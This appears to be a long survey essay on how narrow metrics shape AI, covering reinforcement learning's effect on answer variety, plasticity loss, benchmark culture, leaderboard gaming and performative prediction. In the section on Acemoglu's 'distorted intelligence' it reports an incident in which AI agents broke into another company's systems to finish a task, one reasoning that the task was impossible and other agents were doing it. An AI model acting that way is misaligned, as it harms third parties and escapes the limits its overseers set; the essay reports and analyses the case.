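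The better trade-off depends on how people use the model. A student who asks a question once wants high accuracy, because they won't see the other 255 attempts. A mathematician with a program that checks proofs can run the model thousands of times and keep any proof that passes, so Pass@k matters more to them.

How much variety a model loses depends on the training algorithm as well as the score. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, compared a standard reinforcement learning method called GRPO with evolution strategies, which make small random changes to copies of a model, score the copies, and shift the original towards the changes that did best. Both methods had the same reward and about the same amount of computing. After training on school mathematics, models trained with GRPO scored lower than the originals on both Pass@16 and Pass@32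 in 15 of 18 comparisons. Evolution strategies raised the average Pass@1, Pass@16 and Pass@32, though they improved Pass@1 less than GRPO did.

### Fewer methods or just fewer wordings?

The usual measure of variety in a model's answers is entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it puts nearly all of it on one. A drop in entropy doesn't show whether the model has lost something unimportant, such as a second wording of the same algebra, or a whole method of solving the problem.

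Yu and colleagues therefore sorted correct solutions by mathematical method and calculated an effective number of methods. This number is 4 if a model uses four methods equally often, and about 1.2 if it uses one method 97% of the time and the other three 1% each. Yu and colleagues trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six variants of reinforcement learning. The effective number of methods fell in every trained model for which they could report it. Models that kept more methods also tended to have higher Pass@k at large k, but Yu and colleagues regard that link as exploratory.

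A fall in entropy did not reliably mean that training had harmed the models. One variant drove entropy almost to zero within the first quarter of training, yet the two models still ended with 61% and 71% accuracy on a standard mathematics test. Failed attempts also generally had higher entropy than successful ones, so some of the variety that training removes is variety among failed attempts.

Longer training may do worse damage. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, trained models from two families with five common recipes and saw accuracy climb for a while, then drop abruptly. They argue that training concentrates a model on a single strategy for each problem, while good accuracy across many problems requires several, so accuracy must eventually fall. They prove this mathematically under particular assumptions about the size of the training steps and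 the length of answers. Their remedy gives the model hints towards different strategies during training and stops any one strategy from growing much faster than the rest. It avoided the collapse and beat the other recipes by up to 13 percentage points.

Narrowing may not cause every such collapse. The models with almost no entropy in Yu and colleagues' experiments can't have varied their approach much, yet their accuracy held up through one epoch. Another model's accuracy fell from 61% to 0.2% within 400 training steps. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and it had almost stopped putting a final answer in the box. That looks more like a breakdown in training than a shortage of methods, though the two could be related.

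### Models that become harder to fine-tune

A network's plasticity is its ability to learn new material efficiently. It matters commercially because developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model before using it. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller set of examples, such as good responses to instructions.

More pretraining can make a model worse after fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After the same instruction training, the 3-trillion version was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on some general tests. It did no better than a version with half as much pretraining. The 7-billion-parameter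 OLMo models showed no such effect up to 3 trillion tokens.

To find out why, Springer and colleagues added random noise to the weights of much smaller models. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so it may also disrupt more of what these models have learned. A developer who chose between the two OLMo versions by pretraining score would have picked the one that performed worse after fine-tuning.

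In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) attribute the damage from fine-tuning more to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, than to the number of tokens. Developers usually lower the learning rate during pretraining, which improves the model's predictions but makes small changes to the weights more harmful. In a model with 3 billion parameters, both this sensitivity and the damage from fine-tuning stayed fairly flat while the learning rate was constant, then rose sharply when the developers cut it.

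Rofin and colleagues also describe the harm differently, as forgetting. The long-trained models learn the new material readily enough but forget more of the old, which is nearly the opposite of lost plasticity. Fine-tuning with smaller steps reduced the forgetting. Their evidence comes mostly from models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that it is partly correlational.

The choice of weight decay in pretraining can matter as well. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and 0.1 is the usual value. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models with different values and then fine-tuned them on a range of tasks. In one billion-parameter model with long pretraining, 0.1 gave the best pretraining loss, but 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. This is the clearest case here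 of a narrow metric misleading developers, because somebody who tunes weight decay by pretraining loss will choose a less adaptable model without knowing it. Developers can easily avoid this by fine-tuning a few candidates before choosing. In the largest model in the study, with 4 billion parameters, the same value was best on both measures.

### Learning Vietnamese after eight other languages

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, measured the speed of learning more directly. They trained models on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then started again with fresh English text. After each cycle they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and recorded how quickly its loss fell. They then discarded the copy,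 so the model itself never learned any Vietnamese.

Earlier training on other languages could at first help a model learn Vietnamese. The largest model, with 314 million parameters, improved by more than 1.5% on the measure of Vietnamese learning before it began to get worse. The two smallest, with 5 and 12 million, got worse from the start, and one with 83 million began to get worse only after the seventh cycle. Models of all eight sizes eventually lost some of their ability to learn, although the effect was fairly small.

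Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a formula for when the decline begins:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks of training, and P is the number of parameters, excluding those that only store the vocabulary. Doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8, slightly less than in proportion to its size.

The decline also happened without abrupt switches between languages. Three small models trained on all eight languages mixed together, much as in ordinary pretraining, still got worse at learning Vietnamese. The largest of the three took 475 billion tokens to fall below its starting level, compared with 320 billion under the language cycle. Nobody knows the cause. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues examined several possible causes, including weights that keep growing and units that hardly respond to anything, but none tracked the decline in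 every model.

This is evidence that long training can reduce plasticity, but we can learn little from it about narrow metrics, because predicting text in eight languages is about as broad a task as researchers can set a model of this size. The metric matters mainly because it doesn't measure plasticity, so a developer who watches only the loss on the training languages won't notice the damage.

Training on rewards can even make later learning faster. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, trained pairs of identical copies of a small model on a game in which the model answers A or B twice. One copy usually got a reward when it gave a particular sequence. The other got the same rewards at the same moments, whatever it answered. Both then learned a new version of the game, and the first copy improved more in all eight pairs, by 4 percentage points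 on average. Copies that had received no rewards learned about as fast as those whose rewards were unrelated to their answers, so the difference arose mostly because informative rewards helped later learning, rather than because unrelated rewards hurt it. This is evidence against the idea that optimising a reward always makes a model less able to learn, but the game is tiny and the training was short, so it doesn't contradict the findings on long training.

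### Acemoglu's "distorted intelligence"

Acemoglu suspects that models become more fragile as developers keep adjusting the weights of the whole model to improve its scores in coding, legal work and advanced mathematics. Each round may add a skill by a kind of overfitting, and the new skill may distort how the model performs elsewhere. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) quotes him calling the result a "brittle house of cards" that grows more likely to collapse as people demand more of it. He says the models are too opaque for anyone to be sure.

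His main example is an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, while pursuing a task. One agent wrote in its recorded reasoning that this was outside the intended scope, but that the task was impossible and other agents were doing it. The incident supports the claim that training on task completion can produce harmful behaviour. It doesn't show that the training damaged the model's general abilities, because an agent that breaks into a company to finish its task may be very capable and have bad priorities. Gans similarly replies that an AI could be both superintelligent and distorted.

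The experiments give some support to the overfitting part of the diagnosis. Chen and colleagues' model could no longer solve some problems it used to solve, and fine-tuning made Springer and colleagues' models forget. But when Chen and colleagues trained on one set of problems, accuracy on two different, harder sets rose by about 11 points. This is evidence against overfitting, because accuracy on those sets should have fallen if optimising for each new score mainly distorted performance elsewhere.

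No experiment here tests what Acemoglu describes, which is damage building up in one model as it is trained on a series of different rewards. The language cycle comes closest in design, but it trains models to predict text. A proper test would reward a model for code, then for legal work, then for mathematics, and after each stage measure a set of abilities it was not trained on. It would also need a second model given the same training mixed together, to show whether the sequence or the amount of training caused the damage.

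### The Riemann hypothesis and other open problems

Companies train their most capable systems heavily on checkable tasks, and in 2026 these systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, Mukunda (2026) recalls that OpenAI was describing its models as good at grade-school mathematics three years before it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, on the equations of fluid flow. The solution took 88 hours. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and released it in November. The community that maintains the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

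These results are hard to reconcile with the view that such training only helps a model find what it would have found anyway. If a proof has 1,000 steps and every step must be right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time has about a one in 10⁴⁶ chance of completing it, too low for any realistic number of attempts. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 37%. Real proofs are more complicated, and a system can go back and correct mistakes, but greater reliability on short tasks can still turn into an ability to do long ones, which a fall in Pass@256 on competition problems wouldn't reveal.

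The proofs are weaker evidence about variety. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked on Navier–Stokes. Only one approach had to succeed, so a system could have lost many of its methods and still kept the one that worked. People may also have supplied some direction. Alpöge describes guiding the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until Claude pulled far ahead near the end. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted its method for Navier–Stokes after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

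The results are mixed evidence for Acemoglu's view. People demanded far more of these systems than before, at least in mathematics, and the systems met those demands, which you would not expect if they were fragile. But a proof checker discards every failed attempt, so a finished proof doesn't show how often the system failed. Acemoglu is worried about metrics such as user approval, where no such checker exists and the first answer is usually the one that counts. A system could be excellent at proofs and still be unreliable on tasks judged by those metrics.

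### How far small models are a guide

The experiments on variety used open models with at most about 7 billion parameters, and several ran each method only once. A model of any size that solves a problem about once in eight attempts will almost certainly solve it within 256, so further training on that problem can barely improve Pass@256. But a large model may lose less variety from such training, because its developers can use far more varied problems, stop earlier, or skip problems that the model already solves, as some researchers do with small models.

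Harder problems can also hide narrowing. On the 2025 competition problems, one of the standard methods in Chen and colleagues' comparison improved Pass@k at most values of k up to 256. Yue and colleagues found a decline on problems from the same competition only when they allowed 1,024 attempts. So if a frontier system trains on problems near the limit of its ability, a test with a few hundred attempts might miss any narrowing.

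Larger models seem to keep their plasticity, or ability to learn, for longer. If Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' formula holds beyond the sizes they tested, a model with a billion parameters begins to lose plasticity after about 1.8 trillion training tokens, and one with 8 billion after about 10 trillion. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion, so some widely used small models may already be past that point. For a model with a trillion parameters, the formula gives more than 500 trillion tokens, but such a model is 3,000 times larger than any in the experiment. The formula also covers only pretraining on text, so it doesn't show whether long reinforcement learning would make a frontier model lose plasticity sooner.

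## How benchmarks and publication counts steer research

Developers take many of their ideas from a much larger research community. If that community studies a narrower range of methods, developers have fewer to choose from, however varied each model's answers are. In machine learning, researchers judge a new method mainly by its benchmark score. In other sciences, careers depend heavily on counts of papers and citations. These narrow metrics influence what people study next.

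### From a speech contest to a condition for publication

For its first thirty years, AI research had no agreed way to measure progress. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, tell the field's history using 45 interviews, archives and a database of 90,000 papers. DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave large grants with few conditions to a handful of groups. These groups disagreed about what intelligence was and tested their theories on toy problems such as simplified chess positions. DARPA's managers often lacked the expertise to assess the work, and judged it partly by how nervous researchers looked when presenting it.

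The promised results didn't arrive, and much of the funding ended in the 1980s. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed awarding it by competition. Teams would transcribe recordings they had never heard, and the team with the most correct words would win the grant, but every team had to share its methods.

In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical model narrowly beat the only other entry, which followed rules written by experts. Linguists had dismissed this kind of model as "dumb engineering". It won easily the next year, against more competitors. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) puts these events in a different order, with the 1987 result helping to cause the slump in funding. Koch and Peterson's order seems more likely, because they interviewed officials who had introduced the contests.

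The practice spread well beyond DARPA. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, recounts how a graduate student, David Aha, put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download. Researchers could then train models on one part of a dataset and compare results on the rest. Companies began to run contests too. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, single out the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict people's film ratings, as an event that made benchmarking more competitive.

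Eventually a top score became necessary, though not sufficient, for publication at the leading conferences. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) uses Moritz Hardt's phrase "iron rule" for the requirement that a new algorithm beat the best existing score on a relevant benchmark.

Other measures became less common. Papers used to include a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples, but most now print a table of final scores with the highest in bold. Suppose one method reaches 90% accuracy with a thousand examples and 92% with a million, while another reaches 60% and 95%. A learning curve shows that the first method is much better when data is scarce, whereas the table shows only that the second has the higher final score.

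### Did deep learning crowd out its rivals?

Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, took over the field after a network called AlexNet won a 2012 contest by more than 10 percentage points. The contest used ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs. AlexNet's design was nearly the same as that of a network from 1989, and the main difference was size. Training on graphics cards let its developers increase the number of adjustable weights from about 10,000 to 60 million.

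Koch and Peterson used their database to estimate how many papers appeared on each of five approaches between 1993 and 2018. Research on neural networks began to grow rapidly in 2013, while research on the alternatives, such as support vector machines and Bayesian networks, did not. They call the result a monoculture, a farming term for growing a single crop.

In Koch and Peterson's figures, publication on the other approaches stayed roughly flat while the field as a whole grew very fast. They reasonably count this as a decline in relevance. But as with the patents of companies that adopted ISO 9000, a smaller share doesn't mean that people explored less than before.

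Part of the explanation is that researchers needed top scores to publish. The easiest way to get one is to change the current best model slightly. A new kind of model may start many points behind, like method B in the two-method laboratory, and its inventor might have nothing to publish for years. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing power was the "path of least resistance", because it guaranteed some improvement, while an intellectual breakthrough was unpredictable.

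Deep learning also suited the test unusually well because scores rose reliably with larger networks and more data, and companies such as Google and Facebook had plenty of data and computing power. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a paper on the same history, adds that researchers found large networks harder to judge in other ways because they are so opaque. This made the field depend even more on benchmarks.

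However, the same history offers a good argument for benchmarks, because they rescued an unfashionable method in both 1987 and 2012. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the computer scientist Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning carried a stigma, and thinks the field might have taken many more years to accept it without ImageNet. In the decades before benchmarks, the field made little progress despite the variety of its research. Koch and Peterson themselves conclude that the field advanced fastest after it gave up much of its freedom, and largely because it did.

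A benchmark helps researchers with an unpopular method only once that method can outperform the established ones. In the early 2000s neural networks were slow to train and out of favour, but a small group that included Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio kept working on them. If those researchers had chosen their methods by benchmark results, there might have been no AlexNet to enter in the 2012 ImageNet competition.

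### The same few datasets

A field can also narrow the range of tests it uses. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues studied 133 research tasks, such as face recognition, with data from a website that recorded which datasets each paper used. They measured how concentrated dataset use was with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if researchers use all of a task's datasets equally often, and 1 if they all use the same one.

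Suppose researchers have used a task's five datasets 20 times in total. If the counts are 9, 5, 3, 2 and 1, the coefficient is about 0.48. If they are 11, 5, 2, 1 and 1, it is 0.60. The median across tasks in 2020 was also 0.60. Koch and colleagues estimate that concentration had risen by 0.113 since 2015, slightly less than the difference between the two examples. Concentration was therefore already high and grew moderately, though the trend was weaker in language tasks.

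Datasets from just twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses. Researchers also borrowed heavily from datasets built for other tasks, and only about 7% of papers on image generation used a dataset designed for it. Researchers created new datasets, but their colleagues used them less.

Koch and colleagues accept that some concentration is healthy, because researchers can compare methods only if they share a test. It becomes a problem when a popular dataset is flawed, because everybody's results then have the same flaw. In face recognition, which is used in law enforcement, most research relied on a few datasets, many of them with significant racial and gender biases.

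### Twenty-seven private models

Chatbot Arena, a website that began in 2023, became the best-known ranking of language models. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for each opponent's strength. On the site's scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

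Visitors to Chatbot Arena ask new questions every day, so developers can't just memorise the test. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4.

Choosing the best of many noisy scores produces the same upward bias that Hu and Tang found in self-improvement loops. To measure it, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between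 them.

The effect of testing many different versions is less certain. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

Companies whose models appear in more contests also see more of the questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 30%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test set that closely tracks the site's ranking, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. Training on this data is close to gaming the ranking, although people who ask the same sorts of questions as the site's visitors would probably notice a real improvement.

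The team discloses that most of its members worked for Cohere, whose own models were on the site, and that they began the study because they thought one of those models appeared too rarely. The experiment with identical copies is still convincing, because any difference between the two scores had to be due to chance.

The ranking can also affect which model a company releases. At the end of development, a company often has several versions that are about equally good overall but better at different things. Singh and colleagues point out that a clear lead on a leaderboard can decide which one it releases. The preferences of the people who vote then influence which model everyone else uses.

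### Hardt's defence of rankings

Moritz Hardt, the best-known defender of benchmarks, agrees with most of the criticism of them. Quanta Magazine quotes him calling benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) lists the usual complaints, including narrow research goals, gaming and poor transfer to the real world. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt accepts all of these complaints and asks why benchmarks have still driven so much progress.

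Machine learning researchers put their test data on the internet, and this has worked even though it goes against standard statistical advice. Statisticians advise researchers to lock test data away, because people who repeatedly check their work against the same test will end up fitting its quirks. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of things like frogs and trucks, and many more trials must have gone unreported.

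Hardt argues that benchmarks produce reliable rankings even though their scores are unreliable. A model that gets 90% on one set of pictures may get 80% on a similar set, but the models it beats on the first set will usually do worse than it on the second too. The ranking of popular models on CIFAR-10 largely agrees with their ranking on ImageNet, which agrees with rankings on many other datasets.

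The strongest test used ImageNot, a dataset that researchers built from noisy web data to match ImageNet in size but otherwise differ from it as much as possible. They trained the main network designs of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. Other researchers collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by the original procedures. Every model did worse on the new images, but gains in accuracy from one model to another on the old images corresponded to larger gains on the new ones. If years of competition had only fitted models to the old images, those gains should have disappeared.

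This evidence makes the concentration on a few datasets less worrying. Someone choosing between two designs may need only one popular dataset to find out which is better. ImageNet is also an exception to the popular version of Goodhart's law, since researchers targeted it for nearly a decade and it remained a good guide to which models were better.

*Position* (2026), which argues that researchers should value ideas over leaderboard gains, disagrees. It cites studies in which the winner depended on the choice of test set, or rerunning the training with a different random start changed the score by more than the reported improvement. Both sides could be right, because the designs in the ImageNot comparison came from years of progress and probably differed a lot, while many papers report a small gain over the previous best.

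Stable rankings also do not help a method that nobody has entered. The ImageNot comparison ranked designs from the deep learning period by accuracy. It did not measure which designs would be easiest to understand, or test whether something outside deep learning might have done better.

### Why language models are harder to rank

Hardt thinks large language models have undermined this stability. One reason is that developers train them on vast amounts of web text, and outsiders don't know what each model's training data contains. A worse model may score higher because its training data happened to resemble the test. Hardt proposes training every model on the same task-relevant data before testing it.

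Another reason is that people now use one model for many kinds of task, so they combine many tests into a single ranking. Voting theory shows that every way of doing this has problems. Suppose models A and B take three tests, and the model with the best average position wins overall. A wins two tests and B wins one, so A comes first. Then two weak models, C and D, join. If both beat A on the test that B won, but finish behind A and B on the other two, B now comes first, even though A's and B's scores haven't changed.

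| Test | Order with two models | Order with four models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | A, B | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | B, A | B, C, D, A |
| Average position of A | 1.33 | 2 |
| Average position of B | 1.67 | 1.67 |

B now ranks first, although neither A nor B has changed and nobody would choose C or D. Hardt reports that adding weak models can also reorder the leaders on popular benchmarks. The more varied the tests are, the more sensitive the ranking becomes to irrelevant changes such as these additions.

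The most serious difficulty is that people can no longer reliably mark the best models' answers. Developers can use other models as judges, but these tend to favour their own answers. Statisticians can correct this bias using a small number of human judgments. However, when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgments would.

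### Has progress slowed?

If leaderboards had led AI research into a dead end, progress should have slowed by now. The AI researcher François Chollet told Koch and Peterson that returns from larger models had been diminishing for years. He guessed that training runs costing $10 billion might produce models only 20% better.

Progress since then has far exceeded that guess. Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude only about three years after OpenAI was describing its models as good at grade-school mathematics. We can't tell from the proof how much of the improvement came from larger models and how much from new methods, so Chollet could still be right about size alone. But a field in a dead end would hardly have got so far so quickly.

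Benchmark scores are weaker evidence of progress than they seem, partly because an average doesn't show how dependable a model is. Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly. One always fails the same tenth of the questions, while the other has a one in ten chance of failing any question. A leaderboard would rank them equally, but people can learn what not to ask the first model, while they can never fully rely on the second.

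None of this shows how good the neglected approaches might have been. In the two-method laboratory, A improved every month for five months, but its record contained no information about B. Similarly, the recent record of AI shows that large neural networks have improved very fast, but it would look the same even if another approach would have been faster, cheaper or easier to understand.

Koch and Peterson say that neural network design saw essentially no major innovations from 2017 to 2021, after the arrival of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But they also lack the comparison needed to tell whether researchers stopped looking too early or had found something hard to beat. People who suspect that researchers stopped too early need some evidence that an alternative improves quickly when funded. Such evidence is expensive to produce, partly because current chips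 and software suit the dominant approach.

### How AI affects the range of topics in science

Scientists in other fields increasingly use AI in their research. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Nature*, 2026) examines how this affects their careers and the topics they study. The researchers used a language model to search 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in six natural sciences, and found about 311,000 (0.75%) that used AI.

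Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took 7.3 years on average to lead a project, compared with 8.7 for the others. The advantage remained when the researchers compared people with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish the cause, and the most productive scientists may have been the quickest to adopt AI.

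To measure the range of topics, they used a program that turns a paper's text into a list of 768 numbers. You can think of these as coordinates on a map, where papers about similar things lie close together. For each field, they drew 1,000 AI papers at random and found the centre of the group, *c*. If *pᵢ* is the position of paper *i*, the group's "knowledge extent" is

KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

or the distance from the centre to the paper furthest away. They did the same with 1,000 papers that didn't use AI, and repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times.

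The median extent of the AI papers was 4.63% smaller, and it was smaller in all six sciences and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. This measure could be misleading by itself because a single unusual paper sets the value for each sample. But AI papers were also more concentrated on a second measure, which depends on how evenly papers spread across topics. However, AI papers share a technical vocabulary, which might place them closer together on the map even when their subjects differ.

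Hao and colleagues found that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics than other papers from the same field. They describe this as AI shrinking the range of topics that science studies, which goes further than their comparison allows. The field's range would shrink only if AI papers replaced papers on the topics that AI papers don't cover. That can't have happened on a large scale, because fewer than one paper in a hundred used AI over the whole period. It could happen in future, because the share is growing quickly and the career rewards for using AI are large.

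The concentration is probably due to AI's need for data. Hao and colleagues found that scientists used AI disproportionately on topics with plenty of data, while a topic's earlier impact and its priority for funders made almost no difference. They worry that scientists will leave aside questions about the origins of natural phenomena, for which data is necessarily scarce. They compare scientists to climbers who all take the same route up a popular mountain when there may be a higher one elsewhere, which is the same local optimum problem on the scale of a whole science.

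Hao and colleagues also measured how often papers that cite the same earlier work cite each other. Ten such papers form 45 pairs, and in each pair the later paper could cite the earlier one. Papers that cited AI research made 22% fewer of these links than papers that cited other research. Hao and colleagues call these groups "lonely crowds", because many people work on the same popular topic without building on each other's results, and sometimes duplicate them. They add that some overlap is useful because it helps scientists check one another's findings.

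Methods are shifting as well. *From inference to prediction* (2026) finds that since 2015, deep learning and AI have grown faster than scientific output as a whole, while linear and logistic regression have grown more slowly than that output or not at all. Regression lets a researcher estimate how strongly each factor, such as smoking or age, is associated with a disease. A deep network may predict the disease better without giving an explanation people can understand. As in Koch and Peterson's history of AI, the evidence is mostly about shares of a growing total.

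### A study that found more novelty

Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, seem to find the opposite. They compared about 700,000 papers that used or developed AI with 430,000 that didn't, and measured two kinds of novelty. They counted a paper as having an unusual mix of sources if it cited journals that other papers rarely cite together, and as introducing a new idea if it contained a phrase that nobody had used before and that at least one later paper repeated.

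AI papers were 16.1 percentage points more likely than papers without AI to be in the top tenth of their field for unusual mixes of sources, and 5 points more likely to introduce a new phrase. These figures account for differences in year, field, number of authors and other factors. The table shows how the results varied with the way researchers used AI, in percentage points relative to papers without AI.

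| Type of AI paper | Top tenth for unusual sources | Introduces a new phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Applies an existing AI tool | +19.1 | +2.3 |
| Adapts AI to a particular problem | +12.0 | +10.2 |
| Develops new AI methods | +10.3 | +7.3 |

Ding and colleagues warn that the first column may be partly, perhaps largely, automatic. A biologist who uses image-recognition software has to cite both computer science and biology, and that combination counts as unusual even if the biology is routine. The second column avoids this problem. Papers that only apply a tool have a small advantage on it, but papers that adapt AI to a problem do much better, and that result is harder to dismiss.

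The two studies can both be correct because Ding and colleagues score each paper separately, while Hao and colleagues measure the range of topics a group of papers covers. If a hundred biologists all apply the same software to the same public collection of cell images, each paper may count as novel because it cites a combination of journals that few biologists cite, even though all hundred papers are on nearly the same topic. If another hundred biologists each study a different beetle and cite only the usual beetle journals, none of their papers counts as novel, but together they cover a wide range of topics.

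Both studies also miss scientists who use AI only to draft text or suggest ideas, because papers often don't mention it. Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Qian and colleagues that examined this kind of use in NIH grant applications. Proposals written with AI help were more likely to win funding but tended to be less distinct from earlier research. An applicant who needs a grant therefore has a good reason to use AI, even if the agency ends up funding a less varied set of projects.

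## How deployed systems reshape the behaviour they measure

If AI-assisted proposals win more grants, a model later trained on successful proposals will learn partly from text that earlier models helped write. Something similar happens whenever people act on a system's output and the developer then uses their behaviour as training data. A metric calculated on that data partly measures the system's own effects, so a good score may only mean that people have adjusted to the system.

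### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out the mathematics of this problem in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. In one of their examples, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges the borrower a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Ordinary machine learning looks for the model with the lowest average loss on a fixed distribution of data. Here the distribution depends on the model. If θ stands for the model's settings and D(θ) for the data that people produce once the model is in use, the developer should care about

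PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

where ℓ is the loss and E means the average. A model is optimal if no other model has a lower PR. It is stable if no other model would do better on the data that it has itself brought about. Retraining a stable model on fresh data gives back the same model, so a developer who retrains every month will see no reason to change anything.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model can be the worst one available. Their proof uses a formula that fits the example of a news app that shows up to ten local stories a day. Readers who see more local news get more interested in it, so their interest is 0.8 times the number of stories. The app's daily profit is the number of stories times readers' interest, minus half the square of the number of stories.

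With ten stories, interest is 8 and profit is 80 − 50 = 30. The app's model calculates that eight stories would earn a profit of 64 − 32 = 32 if interest stayed at 8, so the app cuts the number to eight. Interest then drops to 6.4 and profit to 19.2. The app retrains its model on the new data and cuts the number of stories again.

| Month | Stories a day | Expected profit | Resulting interest | Actual profit |
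|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | – | 8 | 30 |
| 2 | 8 | 32 | 6.4 | 19.2 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 20.5 | 5.1 | 12.3 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 13.1 | 4.1 | 7.9 |
| Eventually | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each cut is the right decision according to the latest data, but the app ends up with no local news, no profit from it, and data showing that nobody is interested. If it had kept the ten stories, it would have gone on earning 30 a day.

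The outcome depends on how strongly readers respond. If each story added only 0.4 to their interest, local news would always lose money and the app would be right to drop it. Retraining leads to the worst choice when each story adds between 0.5 and 1. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for well-behaved losses and fairly weak responses, retraining settles on a stable model within a certain distance of the optimal one. Miller and colleagues point out that this distance can be so large that the guarantee is useless.

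Their remedy is to estimate how people respond to different models and choose a model with that response in mind. The app would have to explore by trying different numbers of stories, including some that look unprofitable on current data, which retraining alone doesn't do.

The optimal model doesn't necessarily help the people concerned, as an adaptation of a coin-flipping example from Perdomo and colleagues shows. Suppose a bank has two equally large groups of borrowers. If it forecast a 50% chance of repayment for everyone, 70% of the first group and 30% of the second would repay. Cheaper credit raises repayment by 2 points for every 10 points a forecast is above 50%, and forecasts below 50% reduce it at the same rate. Retraining brings the bank to forecasts of 75% and 25%, which exactly match the repayment rates they produce.

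Forecasts of 83% and 17% would nevertheless have a lower average squared error, 0.183 instead of 0.188. They would be too extreme, since 77% and 23% of borrowers would then repay, but they would also make borrowers more predictable, which would lower the error by more than the inaccuracy raised it. In the second group, the bank would improve its score by causing more people to default.

### An algorithm that took cost for need

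A metric can also carry the effects of old decisions into a new system. In the 2010s many American hospitals and insurers used commercial software to find patients with complex health problems who could be offered extra help. One product, which affected millions of patients, gave each patient a risk score by predicting how much their care would cost. Cost was a convenient measure because sick people usually cost more to treat and the insurers already had the bills.

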